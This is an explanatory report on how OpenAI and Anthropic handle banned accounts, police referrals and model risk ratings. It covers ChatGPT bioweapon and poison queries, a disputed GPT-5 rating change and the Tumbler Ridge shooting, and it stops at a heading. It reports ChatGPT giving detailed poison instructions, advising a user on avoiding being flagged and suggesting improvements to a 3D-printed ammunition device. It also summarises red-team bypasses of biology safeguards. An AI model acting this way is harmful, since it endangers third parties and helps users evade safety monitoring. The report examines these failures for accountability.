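# What AI companies do not publish: suspended accounts and risk ratings

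## What AI companies know about misuse and risk

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell access to large language models. These AI systems answer questions, write computer code and increasingly carry out whole tasks on their own. The companies have first-hand knowledge of misuse and risk that nobody else has. Each company can see what its users ask for, including help with fraud, violence or weapons, and knows which users it has banned. It also tests its new models for dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and gives each model a risk rating under its own written rules. The rating determines which protections the model needs.

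People outside the company have good reasons to want both kinds of information. Police would want to know about a user who is planning an attack, and a bank would want to know that a new model can break into well-defended networks. They mostly depend on the company to tell them, and what it can tell them depends on what it records under its own procedures.

### From a flagged chat to a ban

Suppose that a ChatGPT user spends several evenings asking about weapons and the layout of a particular building. Software checks the messages first. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (programs that sort text or images into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known ones. The company also looks for patterns over time, because a series of conversations may look concerning even when a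 single message does not. A complaint from another person can also start a case, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026. Neither document describes the case files, so the records named below are those the procedure could hardly work without. The first is a flag tied to an account and a stretch of conversation.

A trained reviewer then reads the flagged exchange in context and can dismiss it, escalate it for closer review, or find a violation. Each decision should be on record. The dismissals would be as useful to outsiders as the bans, because the share of flags that reviewers dismiss would show how often the software raises a false alarm.

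If the reviewer finds a violation, OpenAI can warn the user, limit what the account can do or close it, depending on how serious the offence is, any earlier offences and the legal requirements. When it bans someone, the company may also close that person's other accounts and try to block new ones. One person can therefore have several banned accounts, so the number of banned accounts can be higher than the number of people banned.

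In autumn 2026 OpenAI added measures that stop short of a ban. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* describes one, announced on 30 October, that will let ChatGPT end a chat in which the user seems fixated on violence. After several such chats, OpenAI may pause the account for a time. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* describes escalating penalties for attempts to obtain sexual material involving children. ChatGPT removes the conversation, shows a warning and pauses access for 24 hours. Repeat offences can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account and a report to the police. The company decides whether to count a 24-hour pause in a published total of "enforcement actions", and that choice could change the total a lot.

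Anthropic follows a similar procedure, warning users whose prompts appear to break its rules. For customers of its API (the interface through which developers build Claude into their own products), the warnings depend on how much violating behaviour it sees across the whole account. Its stated reasons for a ban are repeated violations of its usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaches of the terms of service. Unless the company reports bans by reason, a single total combines people who signed up from an unsupported location with people who asked for help with a bomb.

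A banned user can appeal. OpenAI "may notify" the user of the action and the reasons for it, takes appeals by email or through its support service, and reverses the action if the appeal succeeds. At Anthropic, the user logs in with the banned account and fills in a form for the company's Safeguards team. An appeal produces a second decision on the same case, and a reversal is the closest thing in the record to an admitted error. Reversals are only a rough measure of error, because they leave out wrongly banned users who never appeal and dangerous users whom the reviewer cleared.

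Most cases end there, between the company and the user, and OpenAI states that this is true even of most bans over violence. A smaller number go to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria, sometimes with help from mental health and behavioural experts. The test for a police referral, meaning the company's own decision to tell law enforcement about a user, is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". OpenAI describes its criteria as flexible, in that the user need not have spelled out a target, a means and a time. The investigation produces a risk assessment and then a decision on whether to refer the user. Police receive the referrals, but decisions not to refer stay in the company's files, though they may be the ones people most want to read after an attack.

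### From a capability test to a rating

Models go through a separate procedure, with different staff and paperwork. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets out the company's rules for it. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. It is concerned with harms that OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so a model is not rated on whether it could help someone defraud a pensioner.

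There are two levels:

- **High**: the model significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon.
- **Critical**: the model presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to severe harm, without ready precedent, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel biological agent.

A model rated High needs adequate safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access) before release. A model rated Critical needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and the 2025 text calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified what safeguards would be adequate. OpenAI was rewriting these rules in August 2026 but continued to use the two levels (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

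Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It uses "capability thresholds" instead of OpenAI's High and Critical levels, and a model that reaches a threshold must have matching security and deployment protections. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) listed thresholds in two fields, autonomous AI research and CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). It also studied cybersecurity but named no threshold for it. Anthropic says the policy is designed to evolve, so the list holds only for that date. The two companies' levels do not match one to one, so their ratings are not directly comparable.

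OpenAI starts rating a model's risk with automated tests. Each test has a preset score at which the model may have reached a risk threshold. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. If the automated results leave doubt, the company can order "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out the dangerous behaviour.

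The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of leaders from across OpenAI. The group compares the report with the written threshold, but the framework allows for "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are, rather than a decision based on test scores alone. If the group finds that the model has crossed a threshold, it reviews a Safeguards Report, which describes how the harm could happen, the protections against each route, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI commits to documenting the reports and the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary.

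OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model it tested in the summer of 2026, shows that a company can disclose a possible risk level within a day, before it has settled on a rating. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that after several days of internal tests it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out a Critical level in cybersecurity. After more tests, it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

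The public version usually appears in the system card, the document a company issues with a model to report its tests, rating and safeguards. For "major deployments", OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each field and its reasons for releasing the model, plus the safeguards if the model is rated High or above. It reserves the right to redact or summarise to protect safety or intellectual property. Anthropic issues a card or an addendum with each new model family. Because both companies tie publication to releases, they have no equally regular way to publish a judgement that changes between releases.

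### Four audiences

"Disclosure" can mean telling the public, a regulator, an outside evaluator or the police, and a company can tell any one of them without telling the others.

AI companies publish system cards, some statistics and selected case studies. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) covers a typical set of cases, which OpenAI released in February 2026. They describe accounts that OpenAI had banned, including some linked to Chinese law enforcement, to romance scammers and to a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Such case studies help explain the methods used, but they cannot show how common each kind of misuse is, because OpenAI chooses the cases.

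In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit the new rules in California and the European Union. The framework covers how OpenAI assesses large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks on critical systems. A regulator who wanted information about one banned user would have to request it another way.

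Outside evaluators see more of the company than anyone else on the list, but their access is limited. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that test AI systems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, they may receive unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and access to monitoring systems. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal, so the public may learn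 only that something was withheld.

Critics think the assessors have too little access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to give them more access over time. The dispute has little bearing on misuse, because these first assessments cover how models behave in training and internal use, not bans of ordinary users.

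Police get information about individuals through referrals and legal requests, and in limited circumstances OpenAI (2025) may also disclose user data to them in an emergency. For the second half of 2025, OpenAI counted ten emergency requests from authorities and disclosed data in response to one. OpenAI sends reports of child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house, which reviews them and passes them to law enforcement. An officer who receives a report may know a suspect's name and have the images, while the public sees only a total.

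### Unknown, unpublished or unusable

Outsiders may be unable to find a fact because nobody has it. OpenAI cannot count the misuse that its software never flagged. Its risk ratings also rest on incomplete information. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Filling these gaps requires better detection and better tests, because companies cannot disclose what they do not know.

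Companies record other facts but do not publish them, such as the full Safeguards Report behind a redacted system card or the reasons for not referring a particular user to the police. These are the facts that a duty to disclose could cover, and the arguments over privacy, security and commercial secrecy are about them.

Companies also publish some figures in a form that supports few conclusions. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for the figure. Without the number of cases that reviewers considered, or a figure for an earlier quarter, a reader cannot tell whether 200 is many or few, or whether it reflects more danger or more caution. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026, but an earlier edition explained that several reports can concern the same user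 or the same image, so readers cannot work out the number of offenders from the total. Companies could fix these problems fairly easily by publishing a denominator (the total that turns a count into a rate), a stable definition and a comparison over time. OpenAI could supply these in its first Community Safety Report, which is due in early 2027, with updates every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

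### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Much of the present practice goes back to two sets of voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted commitments at the White House. They promised to publish a report with each significant new model, covering its abilities, limits and safety tests, with results on dangerous capabilities as far as they could responsibly disclose them. They also agreed to work towards sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

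At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, to publish a safety framework based on them, and to be open about how they carried it out. They could withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They could share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments.

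The companies promised a written scale for risk ratings and a report when a model comes out. They set no deadline for telling the public that the rating of a model already in use had changed. They also did not promise to publish anything about banned users, including how many there were or how often appeals succeeded. Anthropic (2025) began publishing figures for banned accounts, appeals and overturned bans in February 2025. Neither text required this, so Anthropic could narrow or drop the series.

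## ChatGPT users banned over poison and bioweapon requests

The Wall Street Journal reported on 25 July 2026 that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025. Some of them got detailed answers. OpenAI banned the users but did not report them to the authorities. The newspaper also claimed that OpenAI had rated GPT-5, released in August 2025, as high-risk in biology and then lowered the rating that autumn. The account of the bans is fairly well supported, but the claim about the rating is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI has published.

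### What the Journal reported

The Journal relied largely on unnamed sources. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, lists them as current and former employees of the major AI companies, including OpenAI, as well as policy advisers and bioweapons researchers. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate". The Journal attributed that verdict to "people familiar with the matter", so readers cannot tell who the experts were or how many exchanges they read. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5 was released, and that some users got step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow.

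Unnamed insiders may have grievances, and only OpenAI holds the full conversation logs. But in its replies to the Journal, as relayed by other outlets, the company did not dispute the bans or the lack of police reports. It added that most of the requests concerned poisons.

The rest of OpenAI's reply was general. A spokesperson said its safety measures had become "significantly stronger", according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*. The company said it trains its models to refuse requests for help hurting people and tests each model for safety before release. It also told the Journal that it can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. This may well be true of the banned users, since OpenAI did find them, but some had already received answers by then.

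OpenAI repeated its published standard that it notifies police when there is an imminent and credible risk of harm, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. In its earlier *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI committed to banning users who tried to create a biological threat, and said it "may" notify law enforcement in "extreme cases". Readers of that card could have expected many bans and few police reports. US law did not generally require more, although members of both parties have introduced bills in Congress that would, according to Newsit's *Το ChatGPT μπορεί να δώσει οδηγίες για κατασκευή βιολογικών όπλων*.

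*ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*, a Romanian account, reports that a user asked how to prepare a poison, received a detailed explanation and then mentioned an intention to kill their parents. If the exchange took place as described, the user had mentioned both victims and a method. A reviewer might still have taken the remark for a joke or a provocation, and OpenAI may have known other things about the user's account. Without the company's reasons, an outsider cannot tell whether a reviewer applied the "credible" test well, badly or at all.

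IBTimes UK reports that people put similar questions to Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, but it gives no number for any of them. The figure of "hundreds" exists for OpenAI because people talked to a newspaper about that company, and it does not show that its rivals had fewer such users.

### Errors in the retelling

Outlets in several countries retold the report within days, but they disagree on important points. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) and the Ukrainian Glavcom's *ChatGPT видавав інструкції зі створення біозброї сотням користувачів* both give the impression that hundreds of users received workable instructions. The Decoder reports that hundreds asked and only some got step-by-step guides. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* reports that OpenAI's systems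 blocked most of the requests, but gives no figure. In South Korea, 이 (2026), in *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술*, reports hundreds of inquiries, while most of the other accounts report hundreds of users. One user can send dozens of requests, so the two counts could be far apart. The best-supported version is that hundreds of users asked and some got detailed answers.

The dates also vary. Newsit places the conversations in the summer of 2025, the Romanian report at the start of 2026, and The Decoder at any time since the summer. The Decoder's wording fits best, because requests that began in the summer and continued into 2026 would cover the dates in the other reports. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so any conversation from June or July was with an earlier model, and some of the "hundreds" may never have used GPT-5.

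The date when OpenAI began to monitor for such requests is also easy to mistake. Glavcom mentions a monitoring system that the company deployed in April for the "newer" models o3 and o4-mini. This must mean April 2025, though a reader in July 2026 could take it to mean April 2026. By then GPT-5 had long been out, and OpenAI's GPT-5 card lists o3 and o4-mini as models that GPT-5 replaced. The card, dated the day of GPT-5's release, already describes automated checks on all traffic to gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers, and to the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini.

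OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, also adds no independent confirmation. It is largely an AI-generated summary with no counts, and it carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

### Why the bans came after the answers

The GPT-5 card helps explain how some users got detailed answers even though monitoring was in place from the start. OpenAI first trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to keep its answers on sensitive biology general. A fast classifier then checks whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a second, slower model determines whether the user may see the answer. Separately, software and human reviewers with expertise in biological threats scan conversations to find users to ban.

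OpenAI published test results for both automated checks, which it had first built for ChatGPT agent, a product released before GPT-5. It did not test them again for GPT-5. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the slower model caught about 84 per cent of the dangerous exchanges (a recall of 0.838), and about 65 per cent of its alarms were correct (a precision of 0.647). The figures show that OpenAI knew the filter would miss some dangerous exchanges, but they do not give the error rate in daily use, because ordinary conversations would be easier to sort.

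Human testers also found gaps. OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology to spend ten days looking for ways round the protections. In about 380 hours of work they reported 46 possible methods, three of which produced information that OpenAI considered practically useful for weapons development. The company concluded that its monitor would have blocked those three. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with more inside information than an ordinary attacker would have, found one method that got past every layer. OpenAI was still fixing the weakness when it published the card, and argued that anyone developing such a method would have set off many alarms and eventually lost their account.

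OpenAI expected some dangerous answers to get through and relied on bans as a backstop. It reasoned that causing severe biological harm would take weeks or months of persistent questions, which leaves time to find the user and cut off access. That is plausible for a weapon that could kill thousands, but much less so for poisons, because a single answer may be all a poisoner needs. A ban cannot take that answer back, so the only useful thing the company can still do is report the user.

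The poison requests may also have faced weaker checks. The fast classifier looks for biology, and many poisons are unrelated to it. OpenAI's category of high-risk research covers self-replicating agents, which excludes poisons, although a separate category covers biological weapons more generally. The company also prioritized biological tests over chemical ones because it considers biological threats more severe. Its description of the automated checks leaves out gpt-5-main, the fast model that handles most everyday questions. Any of these gaps could explain how some users got their answers, but OpenAI's reported replies don't confirm or rule out any of them.

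### How much danger there was

OpenAI said most of the requests concerned poisons, which makes the average case less alarming than the headlines about bioweapons suggest. A poisoner usually threatens one person or a few, while the company's framework for rating models deals with harm to thousands. Many people, including crime novelists and anxious parents, also have innocent reasons to ask about poisons.

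According to the Romanian account, the Journal was unsure whether the users were trying to make weapons or only testing the chatbot's limits. Someone trying to embarrass ChatGPT for fun can trigger the same alerts as someone planning an attack. A ban is therefore weak evidence that a user was dangerous, and a newspaper's count of banned users doesn't show how many intended to poison anyone.

Some scientists doubt that chatbots make biological weapons much easier to produce. In Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai who once worked in a Defense Department laboratory, compares viruses to complex machines. Making a viable virus takes specialised knowledge, equipment and repeated work by hand. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that Google,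 OpenAI and Anthropic argue their chatbots' output reflects information that is already public and does not enable real-world harm.

A library may hold the same facts as a chatbot, but a novice has to know which ones to look for, which weakens the public-information argument. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, tested one chatbot for its maker and found that it volunteered steps he had not requested. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said. Palacios' argument is stronger, but it applies to viruses, and most of the requests concerned poisons. Poisons put fewer people at risk but generally take less skill and equipment, so each user was more likely to be able to act on the answer.

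OpenAI's executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals would block health researchers. The company's test figures partly support this concern. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI said it had tuned the monitor to catch as much dangerous material as possible and accepted that it would sometimes block safe uses. If a filter raises false alarms about a third of the time on difficult cases, it will block some people doing legitimate work on pathogens. SFist reports that some scientists also worry that tighter limits could slow drug discovery.

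In August 2025 OpenAI was already building a programme to give vetted researchers a less restricted version of gpt-5-thinking. They would get detailed answers on sensitive biology, while the system would still block help with weapons. Vetting suits established laboratories better than students or people working alone, so some legitimate users would still lose out. But the programme weakens the case for giving anonymous users detailed answers in order to help scientists. The argument about refusals also doesn't affect whether OpenAI should have published the number of bans.

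### Figures that OpenAI did not publish

A few totals would tell outsiders much more about these cases, and they would not require OpenAI to print a single conversation:

- The exact number of bans. "Hundreds" could mean 200 or 900.
- The period they cover. Three hundred bans in the weeks after a launch would suggest a surge that the new model set off. The same number spread over a year might be ordinary traffic.
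- How many requests ChatGPT refused. Business Today's "majority" could mean 51 per cent or 99 per cent. The test scores in system cards cannot fill this gap, because OpenAI builds many of the tests from hard cases. In its preview card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".
- How many banned users came back. A ban protects the public only if it keeps the person out.
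- How many cases staff reviewed for a police referral. If they examined 300 and found no imminent threat, the argument would be about where OpenAI sets the bar. If they examined five, it would be about who looked.

The last figure matters most for judging the decision not to call the police. An earlier Journal report put OpenAI's usual number of referrals at 15 to 30 a year, according to Inshorts' summary, *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. Referring even a small share of these users would have noticeably increased that number.

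### Whether OpenAI lowered GPT-5's rating

OpenAI first published GPT-5's risk rating in the system card of 7 August 2025. It treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and chemistry. It placed the GPT-5 models below High in cybersecurity, and gpt-5-thinking below High in speeding up AI research. The Decoder and Business Today both describe the high-risk label as an internal finding, but OpenAI announced it in the card's introduction.

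The Decoder also makes the rating sound firmer than it was. It reports that OpenAI flagged the model because it could help users with limited education create biological hazards. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" of this and that the model was "on the cusp" of the threshold. The company chose the High rating as a precaution, mainly to have its safeguards ready for more capable updates.

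The test results help explain the hesitation. SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risk, found gpt-5-thinking about as capable as o3. OpenAI had not treated o3 as High, since ChatGPT agent was its first release to get that rating. In two of OpenAI's own tests, gpt-5-thinking beat o3 by one percentage point at correcting mistakes in laboratory procedures, while o3 scored higher on the practical knowledge that scientists seldom write down. Given these results, OpenAI could reasonably have decided a few months later that gpt-5-thinking did not belong at High.

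The card shows no such decision. A copy from 30 May 2026, more than half a year after the supposed change, still has the High rating. OpenAI's replies, as reported by Pearl, IBTimes UK, Herald Business and The Decoder, deal with refusals, testing and the police, but not with the claim about the rating.

The simplest explanation is that the Journal's report, or The Decoder's retelling of it, was imprecise. The Decoder covers the claim in one sentence, which gives no date more exact than "that fall" and doesn't specify the version of GPT-5 or the field of risk. An employee who heard executives ask for fewer refusals could easily have described this as OpenAI downgrading the risk. But OpenAI can make a model more willing to answer and still leave its rating at High, provided it judges the safeguards adequate. The Journal's notes, or the document its source had in mind, would show whether the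 formal rating changed.

Another possibility is that OpenAI did lower a rating, but a different one. Staff may have reduced the priority of a known safety problem or reassessed one version of the model. At launch, "GPT-5" covered gpt-5-main, gpt-5-thinking, their mini versions, an even smaller nano version and a more powerful "pro" setting. OpenAI does not always assess each version separately. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI (2026) generally treats that model's safety results as a good guide to GPT-5.5 Pro, and tests Pro separately only where it expects a material difference. A source could have meant a smaller version or a successor, and a reporter could have shortened the name to GPT-5.

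The cards for the successors offer a partial check on this. If a model released in late 2025 had a lower biological rating, a mix-up of names would be quite likely. If every successor was rated High, a mix-up with a successor would be less likely, but GPT-5 could still have been confused with a smaller version of itself. A downgrade of GPT-5 would also be harder to explain, since OpenAI would have lowered its rating while rating closely related models High. But each card rates only its own model, so even a complete set could not prove that GPT-5's rating stayed the same after release.

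The most serious possibility is that OpenAI formally lowered the rating without telling the public. Its framework ties publication to major releases, so this would not clearly have broken a promise. The effect could have been large, because the strict safeguards depend on the High rating. Lowering the rating would also fit the reported pressure to refuse fewer requests, but that pressure is not evidence that OpenAI did so.

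OpenAI's editing habits are moderate evidence against a hidden revision. Its *Deployment safety* page lists addenda and dated updates to its cards, and the GPT-5.5 card notes an update on 24 April 2026. The page shows only recent items, so the absence of an autumn 2025 notice for GPT-5 means little. The GPT-5 card is stronger evidence. It now cites a 2026 paper, so someone at OpenAI edited the text after the alleged downgrade and left the High rating as it was. If the rating had changed by then, the card's introduction contained a false statement. That could happen through carelessness, since the person who added the technical passage might not have known about the change.

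The card's heading still reads 7 August 2025 after this edit, so the date is a poor guide to the card's contents. Outsiders need saved copies to find out what changed and when. ConductAtlas' *Document monitoring timeline* (2026) records changes to the page of the GPT-5.5 card, even ones as small as a new set of links at the bottom on 11 July 2026. A similar log of the GPT-5 card from September to December 2025 would show whether OpenAI altered the published rating and later restored it, but not decisions that never reached the website.

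Establishing whether OpenAI lowered the rating would require its internal records. A formal change should have left documents there, including a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. Technical logs would also help, by showing whether the monitor kept running on all gpt-5-thinking traffic through the winter. If it did, any lowering of the rating had little immediate effect on that protection. If OpenAI switched the monitor off or narrowed its coverage, the Journal's claim would look much stronger.

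An imprecise report or a change to some other rating is more likely than a hidden revision, mainly because OpenAI left the High rating in a document it continued to edit. This judgement is tentative because it relies on a published card, and any revision would have happened inside the company. OpenAI could settle the question by stating gpt-5-thinking's biological rating at the end of 2025 and the date of any change.

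## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and OpenAI's count of police referrals

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school and died there, apparently by suicide, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and had considered telling the police. It has since explained parts of that decision under its own name, which it has not done for the users who asked about poisons.

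### What OpenAI knew before the attack

The fullest official account is a letter of 26 February from Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers, who considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether OpenAI should tell the police. OpenAI found a violation and closed the account, but it did not see the "credible and imminent planning" it then required for a referral.

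The Wall Street Journal's account, based on unnamed sources, makes the decision look much closer. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of that account, about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* adds that Van Rootselaar had described gun violence over several days, that some employees saw this as a sign of real danger and wanted to call the police, and that OpenAI's leaders decided against it. O'Leary's letter is consistent with this but doesn't mention the disagreement.

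Van Rootselaar got around the ban by using a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders missed. OpenAI discovered the account after her name became public. O'Leary did not give its dates or contents. According to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026), the magazine Mother Jones later published some of her conversations. In one, ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid being flagged. In another, from the months before the attack, it praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer, and it later suggested improvements. Any of these chats from after June 2025 must have been on an account that OpenAI had failed to catch.

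The Journal first reported the ban, and OpenAI confirmed it on 20 February, ten days after the shooting. The next day, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that the company had contacted them after the attack, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

### What Canadian authorities asked for

Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on 24 February to hear about its safety protocols and "escalation thresholds", according to Unpublished's *Minister to meet with OpenAI about Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026). Ministers also asked for a direct point of contact between the company and Canadian police, which O'Leary promised two days later. The ministers said that if OpenAI did not make changes itself, they would write them into two new bills on privacy and online harms, the Canadian business publication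 The Logic reported.

In early March, Solomon asked OpenAI to go back over the messages it had flagged in the past year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him this was already under way, according to The Logic. Solomon also asked experts from the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new protocols.

Solomon had little legal power to enforce these requests. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief addressed to him and a fellow minister, Hayes argued that no Canadian regulator could scrutinise a decision like the one OpenAI took in June 2025. Q107's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI also had no Canadian office, and that the country's privacy commissioner said foreign technology companies are harder to investigate without one.

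The courts have had more success. The British Columbia government, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI for negligence, and OpenAI and Altman asked the federal court in California to keep the chat logs sealed. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law, but the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. Corley allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing practical advice on making explosives. Her ruling concerns Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, but records of the employees' debate would be more useful for judging the decision not to call the police.

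### How the referral test changed

O'Leary wrote to Solomon that OpenAI had worked with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago" on its criteria for referring accounts to police, and had relaxed them for users who do not spell out a plan. OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under the new protocol if it found the account today.

If the looser test was already in force by the winter, OpenAI could have applied it to old bans and referred this one to the police before the shooting on 10 February. O'Leary does not mention any such review. She also credits "continued learnings" for the different result, so part of the change may have come after the attack. The dates of each version of the criteria would show which changes came before it.

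Altman apologised to the town in April. David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to the German broadcaster DW. On 28 April OpenAI published its account of the process, from automated flag to referral. The test for referral was now an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". In June 2025 reviewers had looked for *planning*. The new wording is easier to meet, because a person can be a risk without having described a plan, but the risk must still be "imminent" and "credible", and OpenAI did not define either term.

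The post also gave no figures for bans or referrals, so readers could not tell from it how often OpenAI called the police. Dupré, in *Too Little, Too Late*, described the post's commitments as "unobjectionable", which is fair.

### "Over 200" referrals in three months

OpenAI gave its first clear indication of the number of referrals on 30 October, when it reported in a post on violence prevention and teenage users that it had made "over 200" to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The Journal had put the earlier rate at about 15 to 30 a year, or four to eight a quarter. Taken at face value, the figures imply that referrals rose at least 25-fold.

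The real increase may be smaller. The older figure comes from unnamed sources, and the two figures may not measure the same thing. One of the two news stories that OpenAI linked as examples of useful referrals is about cyberstalking in Florida, a type of case the Journal's sources may not have included. Some of the 200 could also be old cases that OpenAI reopened after Solomon's request. But only a very large difference in definitions would explain the whole gap, so OpenAI probably contacts the police much more often than before.

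The post gives no figure for any earlier quarter. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not name the countries or agencies that received the referrals, or separate threats against particular people from broader plots. It also did not give the number of arrests or charges. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that OpenAI gave no count of banned accounts and that the referral total cannot be checked independently.

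OpenAI claimed that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but the other story it linked shows how hard that is to establish. A 36-year-old farmer in Brazil was accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. A court may yet find that the referral saved the child's life. But the man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, they could have mistaken a role-play for a real plan.

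The farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so his detention began around 20 June. OpenAI must have made its referral before then, which means this case is not one of the 200.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer count. Its next big safety announcement, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, came out on 16 November and dealt with a different problem.

### What the Community Safety Report may add

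The first half-yearly Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. In the October post, OpenAI said the report would explain how it trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to dangerous behaviour, and would include anonymised examples, new protections, policy changes and "relevant data". The company did not commit to publishing any particular statistic, such as referrals by country or the number of bans. The post's introduction uses a different name for the report, "Community Safeguards Report".

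The first edition covers a period that begins in July 2026, after Van Rootselaar's ban, the loosening of the test and the first months following the shooting. Unless OpenAI adds earlier figures, readers won't be able to compare one half-year with another until the second edition, and both half-years will fall after the test was loosened.

### Whether OpenAI should call the police more often

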